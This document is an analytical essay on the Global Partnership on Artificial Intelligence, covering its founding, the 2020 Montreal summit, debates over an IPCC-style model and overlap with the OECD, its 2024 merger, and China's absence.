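# The GPAI Montreal Summit 2020: early expectations, geopolitics and criticisms

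## How the partnership was founded and what met in Montreal

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international initiative on the responsible development and use of AI, in which governments set the direction and experts from research, industry, civil society and the public sector carry out projects. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020. Canada hosted its first plenary from Montreal on 3 and 4 December 2020, and everyone attended online because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

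GPAI grew out of the G7 and took its stated values from the OECD. The G7 is a forum of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose presidency rotates annually; Canada held it in 2018 and France in 2019. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a Paris-based body of mostly rich market democracies that compares its members' policies and agrees on common standards. These include the May 2019 Recommendation on AI, which contains the OECD AI Principles.

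The first part of the Recommendation sets out five non-binding principles, on inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The second part advises governments on national policy and international cooperation. By June 2020 more than 40 countries had endorsed the principles, according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. In the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), GPAI's founders promised to support AI that respects human rights, fundamental freedoms and democratic values, as set out in the Recommendation. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a later revision of the founding rules, names both parts of the Recommendation as values that members share.

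### From a joint statement to a launch

Canada and France made the first proposal on 7 June 2018, just before the G7 summit in the Charlevoix region of Quebec, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced a joint statement on AI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister announces even closer collaboration with France*, 2018). The two governments wanted an "international study group" of government experts and recognised specialists from science, industry and civil society (Global Affairs Canada, *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). The group was to work independently, analyse the scientific, technical and socioeconomic information needed to understand AI and its consequences, and become a "global point of reference" for research results and good practice. A task force had until the end of 2018 to report on how to set it up.

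Carrying out the plan took two years. The body was first called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) and was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Trudeau and ministers from both countries announced the panel's mandate at a G7 conference on AI in December 2018. Its organisational structure became public in May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers, according to Mila's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*. At Biarritz in August 2019, the G7's leaders acknowledged the project under its new name, the Global Partnership. In October, at a forum in Paris, Macron announced that it would have a secretariat at the OECD and two centres of expertise, in Paris and Montreal. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership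 on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* covers most of these steps.

Accounts of the founding often confuse two dates in 2020. On 28 May, the G7's science and technology ministers agreed to go ahead with GPAI. Their declaration (G7, 2020) was mostly about COVID-19, but it listed the launch of GPAI, with the pandemic as part of its initial focus, among five things the ministers "intend" to work on together. The United States had opposed the project until then, and the declaration made it the last G7 country to join, as Inside Global Tech's *White House Hosts G7 Science and Technology Ministerial on COVID-19* (2020) noted.

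The partnership formally launched with fifteen founding members on 15 June, the date on both the founders' joint statement and the Canadian ministry's press release, Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* (2020). The earlier agreement, on 28 May, was among seven governments. According to two footnotes in the joint statement, the European Union had yet to complete its formal accession, and the process of establishing the secretariat at the OECD was in its final stages.

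### The members

The fifteen founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In its *General Introduction* (2020), a set of slides from the month before the summit, GPAI said it was preparing a "next wave of members" that would include emerging and developing countries.

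Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain made up that wave. The Government of Poland's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* gives 4 December as the date on which all four joined. According to a UNESCO press release, reprinted in India Education Diary as *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer* (2020), they joined "following" that day's Council meeting. Either way, GPAI had 19 members after the summit, 18 of them countries. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, became an observer on the two governing bodies. The OECD was the only other international institution with that status.

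### Organs, working groups and money

The organisation chart in GPAI's November 2020 slides has a Council at the top, then a Steering Committee and a Multistakeholder Experts Group, with the working groups below. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) explained what each body did.

The Council consists of ministers or deputy ministers from every member. It provides strategic direction, admits new members by a two-thirds vote and has final authority over decisions. Canada chaired it in 2020–21, and France was to follow.

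The Steering Committee has five government representatives and six from outside government. It turns the Council's direction into work plans and sets up working groups. By the time of the summit, members had elected Italy, Japan and the United States to serve on it with Canada and France.

The Multistakeholder Experts Group includes all of GPAI's experts, who numbered 100 to 150 in 2021 by GPAI's own count. They take part as individuals, and GPAI expected them to volunteer about six to eight hours a month. In 2020 member governments nominated most of them, and GPAI admitted its first self-nominated experts in 2021. The group elects its own chair every year and meets at least once a year.

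The secretariat at the OECD serves the Council and the Steering Committee, and two centres of expertise, in Montreal and Paris, support the experts. The Montreal centre is usually known by its French initials, CEIMIA. Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, runs the Paris centre.

Each centre looks after two of the four working groups. Montreal has Responsible AI and Data Governance, and Paris has Future of Work and Innovation and Commercialization. The co-chairs of Responsible AI were Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Montreal research institute Mila and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher in Paris. They introduced themselves in a blog post, *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI*. Jeni Tennison co-chaired Data Governance. Françoise Soulié-Fogelman of the French association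 Hub FranceIA and Jean-François Gagné, head of the company Element AI, led Innovation and Commercialization, which had 30 experts from 15 countries, according to GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020).

GPAI gained a fifth team because of the pandemic. In July 2020 the task force that was setting up GPAI asked the Responsible AI group to form a subgroup on AI and pandemic response. The subgroup had 21 members and two co-chairs, Alice Oh of the South Korean university KAIST and Paul Suetens. It formally reported to the Responsible AI group but had its own theme and report at the summit.

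Canadian governments had committed money to the Montreal centre before GPAI had its name. In March 2018 Quebec granted C$5 million to create an international AI organisation in Montreal or attract one there. In September 2019 the federal government announced up to C$10 million over five years for the activities of the centre and GPAI. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne presents Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence priorities for 2021* (2021) gives the same figure. Together, the two commitments total up to C$15 million over five years. In June 2020 Science|Business noted that the other 14 founders had not yet disclosed their contributions.

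### Two days online

CEIMIA organised the event under the name "GPAI – Montréal Summit 2020". More than 200 AI experts and fourteen ministerial-level participants from nine countries took part, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2020). During the two-day event, the experts held their plenary, and on 4 December the ministers held the first meeting of the Council.

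The programme followed the working groups' themes. JusticIA's *GPAI* (2020), an announcement from a Quebec research group, lists these as responsible use of AI, data governance, the future of work, pandemic response, and innovation and commercialisation. Chaire santé's *Catherine Régis at GPAI* (2020), for example, lists a panel on access to AI in education with Régis, Sasha Rubel and Wanda Muñoz, from five to six in the afternoon of 3 December.

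The experts also had reports to present, and they had produced them quickly. The Responsible AI group first met on 31 July. In September it invited bids for a review of existing initiatives on responsible AI, received nine, and chose The Future Society, an organisation that works on AI policy. The Future Society submitted its review on 23 November, eight weeks after winning the contract. It picked out 30 promising initiatives and made nine recommendations. The co-chairs drew on these in GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), where they announced five committees for the following months:

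- drug discovery and open science
- climate change
- education
- the governance and transparency of social media
- governance more generally, including ways to certify and audit AI systems

The summit was to include an open workshop on these next projects. According to a notice at the front, the report gives the experts' personal opinions, not necessarily those of GPAI or its members.

The pandemic subgroup worked in much the same way and hired the same organisation, this time to catalogue AI tools developed and used against COVID-19. Its members then scored the resulting recommendations from 1 to 5. The exercise produced three priorities for early 2021, according to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Working Group Report* (2020). The subgroup would help draft a global framework for governing health data, so that legal and ethical barriers did not keep medical data from researchers. It would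 also explain applications such as contact-tracing apps to the public, and look for ways to directly support projects that promised quick relief.

### What the speakers hoped for

The sources disagree about when Trudeau and Macron spoke. GPAI's website dates both speeches to 3 December, but the other evidence favours Friday 4 December. An itinerary that the Prime Minister's Office (2020) issued on 3 December lists Trudeau's remarks for 8:45 a.m., almost certainly the next day, since that morning had already passed. Darpan Magazine's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* (2020) says Trudeau spoke "on Friday", ahead of Macron, and a shorter version of the same report, CFJC Today's *Trudeau stresses digital tech's potential — and dangers — at global AI summit* (2020), is dated 4 December. UNESCO's account also says the two leaders opened the Council meeting on 4 December.

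Trudeau (2020), in *Remarks by Prime Minister of Canada Justin Trudeau*, began with the pandemic, during which the Toronto company BlueDot had used AI to become one of the first in the world to identify and track the spread of COVID-19. He thought technology could do as much for climate change and humanitarian aid, but warned that innovation could also "create new challenges when left unchecked". He offered to work with the other members on a global AI "ecosystem" that would combine responsible innovation with diversity and inclusion, and was pleased that like-minded countries, companies and scientists wanted to develop rules to protect citizens. He admitted that in 2018 nobody had been certain the founders could "pull together something real". The meeting persuaded him that the world could still respond together to a pressing problem, at a time when governments were mostly reforming existing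 institutions.

Macron spoke next, by video. In *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2020) argued that innovation and trust were inseparable and that mass surveillance, discrimination, cybercrime and disinformation were already obstructing progress. He told the experts that their work on biased algorithms and the misuse of data was a way to prevent and correct these harms. Doing so would take coordination between states and other actors, changes in behaviour and "sometimes regulation too". The aim was a fair and transparent digital world that did not reproduce the wrongs of the physical one. He invited everyone to France in 2021 to take stock.

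Joanna Shields, who chaired the Multistakeholder Experts Group and co-chaired the Steering Committee, spoke for the experts. She ran the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI and had been British minister for internet safety after working for Google, AOL and Facebook. In *Why This Matters*, Shields (2020) based her case for GPAI on that career. The technology companies had promised a more equal and connected world, she said, but nobody had built frameworks to govern what they made or thought about how people might misuse it. She argued that the stakes were far higher with AI and that GPAI was a chance to put the frameworks and standards in place early.

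As an example of what such a body could do, she cited WePROTECT, an alliance against online child sexual abuse that she had founded and that 98 countries had joined. She believed that GPAI, too, would achieve more than any country or organisation could alone, and hoped it would become "the leading, global voice" on these questions. To do that, it would have to become better known, find more partners among governments and experts, and have a membership that reflected society. Above all, she told the plenary, the experts had to turn their work into "tangible action".

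## The IPCC model, overlap with the OECD and the fear of a talking shop

Shields wanted GPAI's experts to act, but under the 2018 plan for an IPCC-style panel (IPAI) they would mostly have read research and reported on it. By the time GPAI started work in 2020, the United States had insisted on keeping it out of policy-making, and its host was the OECD, which already had its own AI principles and experts. This raised fair questions about whether the IPCC had ever been a good model for AI and what GPAI could do that the OECD was not already doing.

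### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 countries belonged to it by 2013, according to Hicks and Ward (2013). Those governments meet as "the Panel", decide which reports they want and give each working group a mandate and a work plan. Governments and observer organisations then nominate scientists, and the IPCC picks authors from among them. The authors base the reports on published studies rather than new research. They judge how strong the evidence is and write drafts, which outside experts and governments review. A full round of reports takes several years.

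At the end of an IPCC assessment, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on the text. Under the *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013), a working group's conclusions are not official until the whole Panel has accepted them. The process is slow and gives every government some influence over the wording. But a government cannot easily dismiss the findings later, because its own delegates approved them.

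The IPCC does not recommend policies. Under its principles, reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", and in a statement on its procedures the IPCC (2010) described its information as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The IPCC can estimate, for example, how a given level of emissions would affect sea levels or what cutting emissions would cost, but governments decide what to do.

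### What IPAI borrowed and what GPAI kept

The mandate on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada gave IPAI one clear feature of the IPCC, which was that it would "produce reports and assessments, at the request of its members". IPAI would also follow what the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN were doing on AI and look for gaps. However, the mandate had no review procedure and no step at which governments would agree on a text. IPAI was also not meant to be neutral, as its mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" and its analysis was supposed to guide policy. The suggested themes included data access and the future of work, where a panel could collect evidence, but also "Equity, Responsibility and Public Good".

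In its *Frequently Asked Questions* of November 2021, GPAI still described its task in almost the same words the IPCC uses for its own role. It said it would assess, on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", scientific, technical and socio-economic information about AI's impacts and "options for adaptation and mitigation". The terms "adaptation" and "mitigation" suit climate change better, since there mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means coping with the warming that still happens.

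GPAI borrowed the IPCC's language but not its procedures. That was a real loss if the legal scholar Olivier Leclerc is right that those procedures have been pivotal to the IPCC's legitimacy and credibility when people challenge them. Under the revised terms of reference that GPAI approved in November 2022, ministers "welcome" and discuss the experts' reports and may issue statements based on them, but they do not have to agree on the findings. Every publication carries a disclaimer about whose views it contains.

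Paragraph 2.7 of the terms of reference, quoted in full in *Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson, 2023), moved GPAI further from the original plan. GPAI was to focus on "the application of AI and the implementation of the principles" in an annex (the OECD's principles), "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". The paragraph also excluded "issues of national defence" from GPAI's work. The 2022 revision kept both provisions.

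Backovsky and Bryson write that the Trump administration demanded this restriction. Comments that Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, made to the Associated Press on 28 May 2020 fit their account. He said the American side had worked very hard to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", and he credited changes to the group's scope for the US decision to join. The same news report, which Defense News ran as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), still opened by calling GPAI a panel for setting ethical guidelines.

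On a narrow reading, paragraph 2.7 only barred GPAI from making rules, and its experts remained free to study how governments and companies regulate AI. According to Backovsky and Bryson, that was the original understanding, but for at least the first three years the Steering Committee took the paragraph to rule out the governance of AI, broadly understood, as a topic for the experts. Bryson had inside knowledge, because Germany had nominated her to the first group of GPAI experts. However, some of their article relies on unnamed informants, and it dates the Canadian-French proposal to 2017, a year too early.

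GPAI's own record only partly fits the strict reading. One of its working groups dealt with data governance, and the Responsible AI group was planning a committee on governance more generally. Some of the experts clearly thought at the time of the summit that they could work on governance. The Steering Committee may have narrowed the work afterwards, since it chose which projects went ahead.

### Is AI enough like the climate?

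Nicolas Miailhe, who had co-founded The Future Society, which GPAI's experts would later hire, made the case for an IPCC for AI two weeks after the IPAI announcement. In *AI & Global Governance*, a post for the United Nations University, Miailhe (2018) argued that competition between companies and between states could set off a race to the bottom on safety and ethics. Countries also differed in how much risk they would accept. He cited a 2017 PwC survey in which people in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were roughly twice as willing as people in Britain, Germany and Belgium to let a robot perform major surgery on them. Because interests and attitudes were so far apart, he thought governments first needed "a solid base of facts and benchmarks". The IPCC had provided one for the climate, another complex and uncertain subject, and had prepared the ground for the Paris Agreement.

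Miailhe thought the IPCC had flaws. Critics had complained that it expressed uncertainty imprecisely and paid too little attention to political, ethical and cultural differences. An AI panel would also have to be more careful with "grey literature" (reports not peer-reviewed by a journal), because some writing about AI was fear-mongering.

Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had rejected the whole idea earlier that month. In *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”*, she wrote that the IPCC model might suit climate science, "where there is an objective truth", but would not settle "unanswerable ethical questions" about how AI changes society, or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept in return for technological progress. She also thought there were already enough such initiatives and that more multilateral meetings and working groups would not bring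 progress. She wanted the G7 to spend more public money, write better regulations and get research laboratories working together.

Chivot's point about ethics is weaker than it looks, because the IPCC does not answer ethical questions either. Climate science cannot settle how much people today should give up to protect people in 2100, so the IPCC leaves that to governments. An AI panel could do the same and stick to questions with factual answers, such as how often a face-recognition system misidentifies people with darker skin, or how many jobs in an industry have changed since companies adopted AI. But Chivot had a good case against the actual IPAI mandate, under which the panel was to promote a particular vision of AI and "Acceptance and Adoption of AI" was one of its themes. A panel with that assignment could not have claimed to be as neutral as the IPCC.

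Her complaint about duplication was only partly right. She named a UN centre on AI and robotics, a declaration of cooperation among EU countries and the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics. The last two were purely European, and the expert group was writing guidelines, not assessing research for governments. The real overlap was with the OECD, which she did not mention. Paragraph 2.7 brought GPAI somewhat closer to what she wanted instead by directing it towards applied work, although GPAI relied on volunteers rather than joint research between laboratories.

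Miailhe's comparison has problems too. It took 27 years from the founding of the IPCC to reach the Paris Agreement in 2015, and AI changes much faster than that. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (2024), Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also pointed out that the IPCC can draw on a vast number of weather and climate observations, while only a small group of experts has access to most of the data about AI. A panel that only reads published studies would miss much of what developers know about their own systems. Kerry wrote six years after Miailhe, but companies were already keeping a lot of information to themselves in 2018.

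Backovsky and Bryson raised a more basic objection in 2023. They believed that advocates had presented AI to governments as something like the climate, a natural phenomenon that needed a new science of "machine behavior". According to some of their informants, the G7 governments soon realised that this was misleading. AI is a technology shaped by the companies that build it and the rules they work under, so nobody can study it properly without considering how it is governed.

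This seems right, though it does not rule out an IPCC for AI. Future emissions also depend on policy, so climate scientists project what would happen under several scenarios. An AI panel could do the same for different laws. This would be harder, because the physics of carbon dioxide stays the same whatever governments do, whereas a new law or business model can change the AI systems themselves. The objection is a much stronger argument against the compromise of 2020. If AI and its governance have to be studied together, a body that may not study governance cannot do the IPCC's job, and the strict reading of paragraph 2.7 would have barred GPAI from studying it.

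### The overlap with the OECD

The OECD supplied GPAI's principles and hosted its secretariat, but it also had its own network of AI experts, called ONE AI. In February 2020, four months before GPAI's launch, it also opened an AI Policy Observatory, a platform where countries share information about their policies (Global Government Forum, *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*, 2020). GPAI acknowledged on its website that some of its experts also contributed to ONE AI, and said this helped the two networks complement each other.

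*The Global Partnership on AI takes off*, a blog post by OECD staff published on the day of the launch, defended GPAI against the charge of overlap. It said that the OECD would lead on international policy and GPAI on the technical side. GPAI's "applied co-operation projects, pilots and experiments" would supply evidence for the OECD's policy analysis, and the OECD's work would inform GPAI's discussions.

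This was a sensible way to divide the work, but in 2019 the OECD had described a role for GPAI that was much closer to the IPCC model. According to Global Government Forum, it had expected the partnership to "inform policy debates" with long-term reflection from scientists and other experts. The projects and pilots became more prominent after the negotiations with Washington.

The first results did not fit the new division of labour very well. The experts' main products for the Montreal summit included two surveys, one of responsible-AI initiatives and one of AI tools against COVID-19. The OECD also did this kind of work, and it said in June 2020 that it had already identified where AI could help in the pandemic and made recommendations. GPAI's groups had had only a few months, however, and reviewing what exists is a normal way to begin a practical project.

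It is hard to find anyone who called GPAI a "talking shop" between 2018 and 2020. Chivot's remark about multilateral meetings came closest, though she did not use the phrase. Critics more often complained that too many bodies were working on AI with too little coordination. In May 2020, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) listed GPAI, the OECD's observatory, a new UNESCO programme and a round table at the World Government Summit among the most prominent new initiatives. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had earlier proposed an international AI organisation that would help set standards, and now thought one of these bodies might take on that role. They were worried that nobody was in charge, not that GPAI was copying the OECD. Paragraph 2.7 would keep GPAI from filling that gap.

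### The merger of 2024

GPAI and the OECD gave up the separation four years later. Canada, France and the OECD had an agreement on hosting the secretariat that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members spent that year trying to negotiate a new one and failed, so they extended the old one to 30 June 2024. According to the concept note *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (GPAI, 2024), a working group, initially of 18 members, then came up with two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a new joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name.

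The members' representatives chose the joint partnership on 7 March. On 26 June they approved the final text and gave ministers two days to object, which left two days before the hosting arrangement expired.

The stated aims included "reducing costs and duplication". The new partnership would avoid having "two separate but overlapping Secretariats", and GPAI's experts and ONE AI would merge into one community. Countries that did not already contribute to the OECD's core budget would pay €20,000 a year at first, compared with the €54,000 that members had been paying towards GPAI's secretariat. All members would have equal standing, whether or not they belonged to the OECD. The secretariat that wrote the note was based at the OECD and so had an interest in the outcome, but GPAI's members had asked for the proposal and approved it.

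Two of the changes bear on the arguments of 2020. The main working body, the Plenary, was now to discuss "topics of AI governance and policy" and approve policy analysis and guidance. This ended the division between OECD policy work and GPAI projects. The practical work that had justified a separate GPAI also lost some of its standing. Experts could still propose projects for the common programme, but their work outside it would carry a separate "affiliated" brand and get no money from the partnership's budget.

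This does not prove that the split was a mistake from the beginning, because a failed negotiation forced the decision and the note does not review what GPAI's projects had achieved. Some people also think that overlap is useful. In August 2024, Kerry defended the many networks working on AI because they can try different approaches and others can carry on if one fails. GPAI and the OECD are a poor example of that advantage, since both depended on the same host. When the hosting talks broke down, GPAI had no other host and needed an extension to keep going.

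The partnership has grown, mainly because the merger brought in all OECD countries. Backovsky and Bryson counted 29 members in 2023. By mid-2026 it had 46 countries and the European Union as members, with more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. It is now in practice the OECD's AI programme with some additional countries. Ministers and senior officials met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit, with Singapore and South Korea in the chair. In the co-chairs' summary, GPAI (2026) still based its mission on the OECD AI Principles.

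### The UN takes up the IPCC idea

The International AI Safety Report, which covers only advanced AI, had partly filled the role Canada and France had in mind in 2018. The UN took up the broader role with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In April 2025, while governments were negotiating the panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) considered in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* how much of the IPCC's procedure it should adopt. They wanted a yearly report by experts without direct ties to industry or government, which a council of 40 countries would then approve. A country that disagreed could add a footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. They thought the IPCC's consensus rule was too slow for a field that moves this quickly.

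The panel that the General Assembly established in August 2025 departs further from the IPCC model. Its 40 experts serve as individuals, and no council of governments edits their work. They are to produce a yearly summary of existing research that, like the IPCC's reports, is relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel should work much faster than the IPCC, but governments can ignore its findings more easily because none has agreed to them in advance.

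The United States had become more hostile to such projects by then. In September 2025 Kratsios, now director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected all attempts by international bodies to establish centralised control and global governance of AI. The scientific panel can only review research and has no such powers. In 2020 an assurance of similar limits in GPAI's rules had been enough for Kratsios to support joining.

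## A group of democracies without China

The limits on GPAI's mandate removed Washington's main objection to joining, but Kratsios's reason for joining was China. Several headlines soon described GPAI as a counterweight to Chinese influence, although the founders did not mention this purpose in their joint statement and the rules did not exclude China by name.

### Why the United States changed its mind

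The Trump administration had stayed out for nearly two years because it thought the Canadian and French plan focused too much on regulation and would hold back American innovation. The United States was the last G7 member to agree to the plan, and it held the group's presidency when the science and technology ministers decided on 28 May 2020 to go ahead with GPAI.

Kratsios explained the decision in the press that week, beginning on 27 May with an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020). He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish people who criticised its response to the pandemic, and that it was also giving people colour codes that determined who could go out and who had to quarantine. He said that countries faced "a stark choice" about which vision of AI would prevail, and that the G7 would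 therefore launch GPAI "together with other democratic countries".

In an interview for Bloomberg's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, he acknowledged that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but said this one was important as a check on China's approach to AI. The next day he told the Associated Press that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards at the United Nations on facial recognition and surveillance. Backovsky and Bryson quote a Politico article from shortly after the June launch in which his deputy, Lynne Parker, said more bluntly that GPAI should be "a good counter to China".

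Concern about China was probably a real motive for the United States to join, but it does not explain the timing well. Chinese surveillance was already well known in 2018 and 2019, when the United States was refusing to join. By May 2020, GPAI's mandate had changed and relations with Beijing were poor. The Associated Press report in Defense News linked the decision to the trade war. That same week, Beijing demanded that Washington withdraw its latest export sanctions on Chinese technology companies, which Washington had accused of helping with the crackdown in Xinjiang. The administration also had to explain why it was joining an international body at all, and China was a convenient argument.

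The report suggests that the United States had another motive for joining. Kay Mathiesen, who studies computer ethics at Northeastern University in Boston, pointed out that American companies operate everywhere and might have to follow any rules the other G7 countries developed, even if the United States stayed out. As a member, the United States could prevent GPAI from developing such rules.

Kratsios was worried about Chinese influence on technical standards, but he had also insisted that GPAI would not set standards, so it could not offer a rival standard for facial recognition. At most, its projects could give democracies better evidence to take to the organisations that do write standards.

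### What the founders agreed to say

GPAI's founders did not mention China in their joint statement of 15 June 2020. They referred to "our shared democratic values" and said they looked forward to working with "other interested countries and partners", wording that was consistent with the American view but did not endorse it.

Some of the founders had a different view of China. In its February 2020 white paper on AI, the European Commission said the EU would cooperate with "like-minded countries, but also with global players", provided that cooperation promoted respect for fundamental rights. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, from early 2021, presumed that "global players" included China.

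At the Montreal summit in December, Trudeau welcomed the interest of like-minded countries in common rules, and Macron listed mass surveillance among the obstacles to progress. Macron's warning applies to China, but also to some practices in democracies. A week before GPAI's launch, IBM had said it was leaving the facial-recognition business. Amazon then barred police from using its facial-recognition software for a year, amid a backlash over the technology's use against racial minorities in the United States.

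Those two announcements appear in The Quint's *India Joins US, EU in Global AI Group*, an Indian news report from the day of the launch. The report still presented GPAI mainly as a counter to China, which it called "conspicuous by its absence", and predicted that Beijing would probably see GPAI as a rival standard-setting body. For India, it stressed the chance to join the "high tables" of AI policy at a time when fewer than a quarter of Indian firms used AI, according to a government paper it quoted.

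Backovsky and Bryson describe India as a "keenly sought and hard-won" founding member of GPAI. But India also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by China and Russia, so it was never a straightforward member of an anti-China bloc.

### Could China have joined?

No rule barred China from joining. In November 2021 GPAI described membership as "open to all countries", including emerging and developing ones. China was absent at first because it was not among the founders, who had started from the G7 and chosen one another before there was any application procedure. It is less clear whether anyone ever asked Beijing if it was interested in joining.

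After the launch, a country applying to join had to send a letter signed by a minister-level official or an ambassador and confirm that it endorsed the values in the OECD Recommendation. A country that had not formally adhered to the Recommendation could endorse the same principles in an annex to GPAI's terms of reference. The Steering Committee then assessed the applicant's commitment to those values, its record of advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and its expertise.

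The second criterion would have been the hardest for China. GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021) suggested eleven metrics for judging applicants, including Freedom House's freedom score, two measures of democracy, an index of AI surveillance and three measures of technical strength. Applicants also had to describe their policies on digital surveillance, online content restrictions and access to public services in no more than 150 words. China would have scored very well on technology but very badly on freedom, since Freedom House classes it as "not free". The document set no pass marks and no rule for weighing one kind of metric against another, so the members had a lot of discretion.

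GPAI had 19 members after the Montreal summit, and admitting another took a two-thirds majority. If every member voted, seven could block an applicant. The G7 countries together could therefore have kept China out, but the United States could not have done so alone.

In practice, a single member's objection may have been enough to keep a country out. Backovsky and Bryson write that at the 2022 meeting in Tokyo, members spent an inordinate amount of time trying to persuade one member to accept an "important nascent democracy", and failed. Backovsky and Bryson do not name either country. The terms of reference approved at that meeting allowed members to vote if one objected, so members apparently preferred not to overrule one another.

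The written rules for joining have been stricter since GPAI's merger with the OECD. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, new members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation itself, and existing members decide on admission by consensus. Any member, including the United States, can therefore now veto China's admission.

### The principles China had already accepted

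China had accepted many of GPAI's stated principles before GPAI existed. At its 2019 summit in Osaka, the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, adopted AI principles based on the OECD's. Brookings also noted that China had written its own AI ethics principles, which matched Western ones "in material ways".

This weakens the claim that shared principles separated GPAI's members from China. Had China applied, it could have pointed to the G20 text as evidence that it met the first criterion. But the G20 principles are not binding, and a government can endorse a privacy principle while building a surveillance system. GPAI's second criterion concerned what a country had done, and the values argument against China was much stronger on that point. The argument would have been more convincing if GPAI had examined its founders in the same way, but the criteria applied to new applicants.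 By 2022, however, the rules did let GPAI review any member's conduct and expel it by a two-thirds vote.

The Russian scholars Pomozova and Litvak (2025) take a more cynical view of such texts. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, they treat AI ethics as a contest over language, closely tied to the traditional geopolitical agenda. They think Russia could compete in this contest despite lagging well behind the United States, China and the EU in AI. Their description fits Kratsios's article, which used ethical language to rally one group of states against another, but it explains Osaka less well, since the rivals there endorsed much the same wording.

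### Was a smaller group better?

The practical case for leaving China out was that countries with similar political systems would agree more easily. Brookings thought China and Russia's presence would limit what the G20 could achieve on AI, and recommended that the United States start with like-minded partners and expand from there. A group that included China would also have found it very hard to criticise the export of surveillance technology. Freedom House had counted 18 countries that bought AI surveillance tools from China by 2018.

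GPAI's own history gives this argument only limited support. One democracy, the United States, held up the project for nearly two years. The G20 adopted its AI principles just a month after the OECD, though this makes the G20 look faster than it was, because it borrowed a text that the OECD's members had already negotiated. A small group can write a text that a larger one then adopts, but GPAI was badly placed to repeat this because its mandate ruled out developing high-level norms.

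Backovsky and Bryson argued in 2023 that if China's AI policy had really been the main concern, a body like the G20 would have been a better venue than one like the G7. They thought China was competent enough in AI to deserve to be treated as a potential partner. They are right if the aim was to change what China does, because a country is unlikely to take direction from a group it does not belong to. China's absence also made the word "Global" in GPAI's name hard to justify.

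But another possible aim was to win over everyone else. According to Backovsky and Bryson, GPAI's experts were initially told that their job was to produce attractive public goods in AI, so that more countries would want to join "the family of liberal democracies". That did not require China's participation. However, GPAI would have needed something substantial to offer, and it relied on volunteers and had little money for projects. In November 2023, Politico Magazine (2023) argued that China was helping partner countries build AI systems while the West wrote rules, and that the United States should also offer these countries education, tools and infrastructure.

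Brookings preferred like-minded partners but did not want to exclude China entirely. It argued that not all Chinese uses of AI were unethical or economically threatening, and that the G20 and the standards bodies gave other countries some influence over Chinese policy. It considered norms for military AI a promising subject for talks between the United States and China, but GPAI could not have hosted those talks because its rules excluded national defence.

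### Companies as the other side

Some of GPAI's experts doubted that it was mainly a response to China. Backovsky and Bryson report that these experts saw corporations as the "other" and thought governments had set up GPAI to become more competent at negotiating with them. On this view, governments knew too little about the technology, and the most influential companies did not take governments seriously.

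The criticism of technology companies in Shields's Montreal speech fits this reading better than it fits Parker's. GPAI's structure fits this reading less well, because some of the experts, including their chair, Shields, came from industry. A body designed to strengthen governments against companies would probably have kept them further apart. The experts' view may reflect what they wanted GPAI to become more than why ministers created it.

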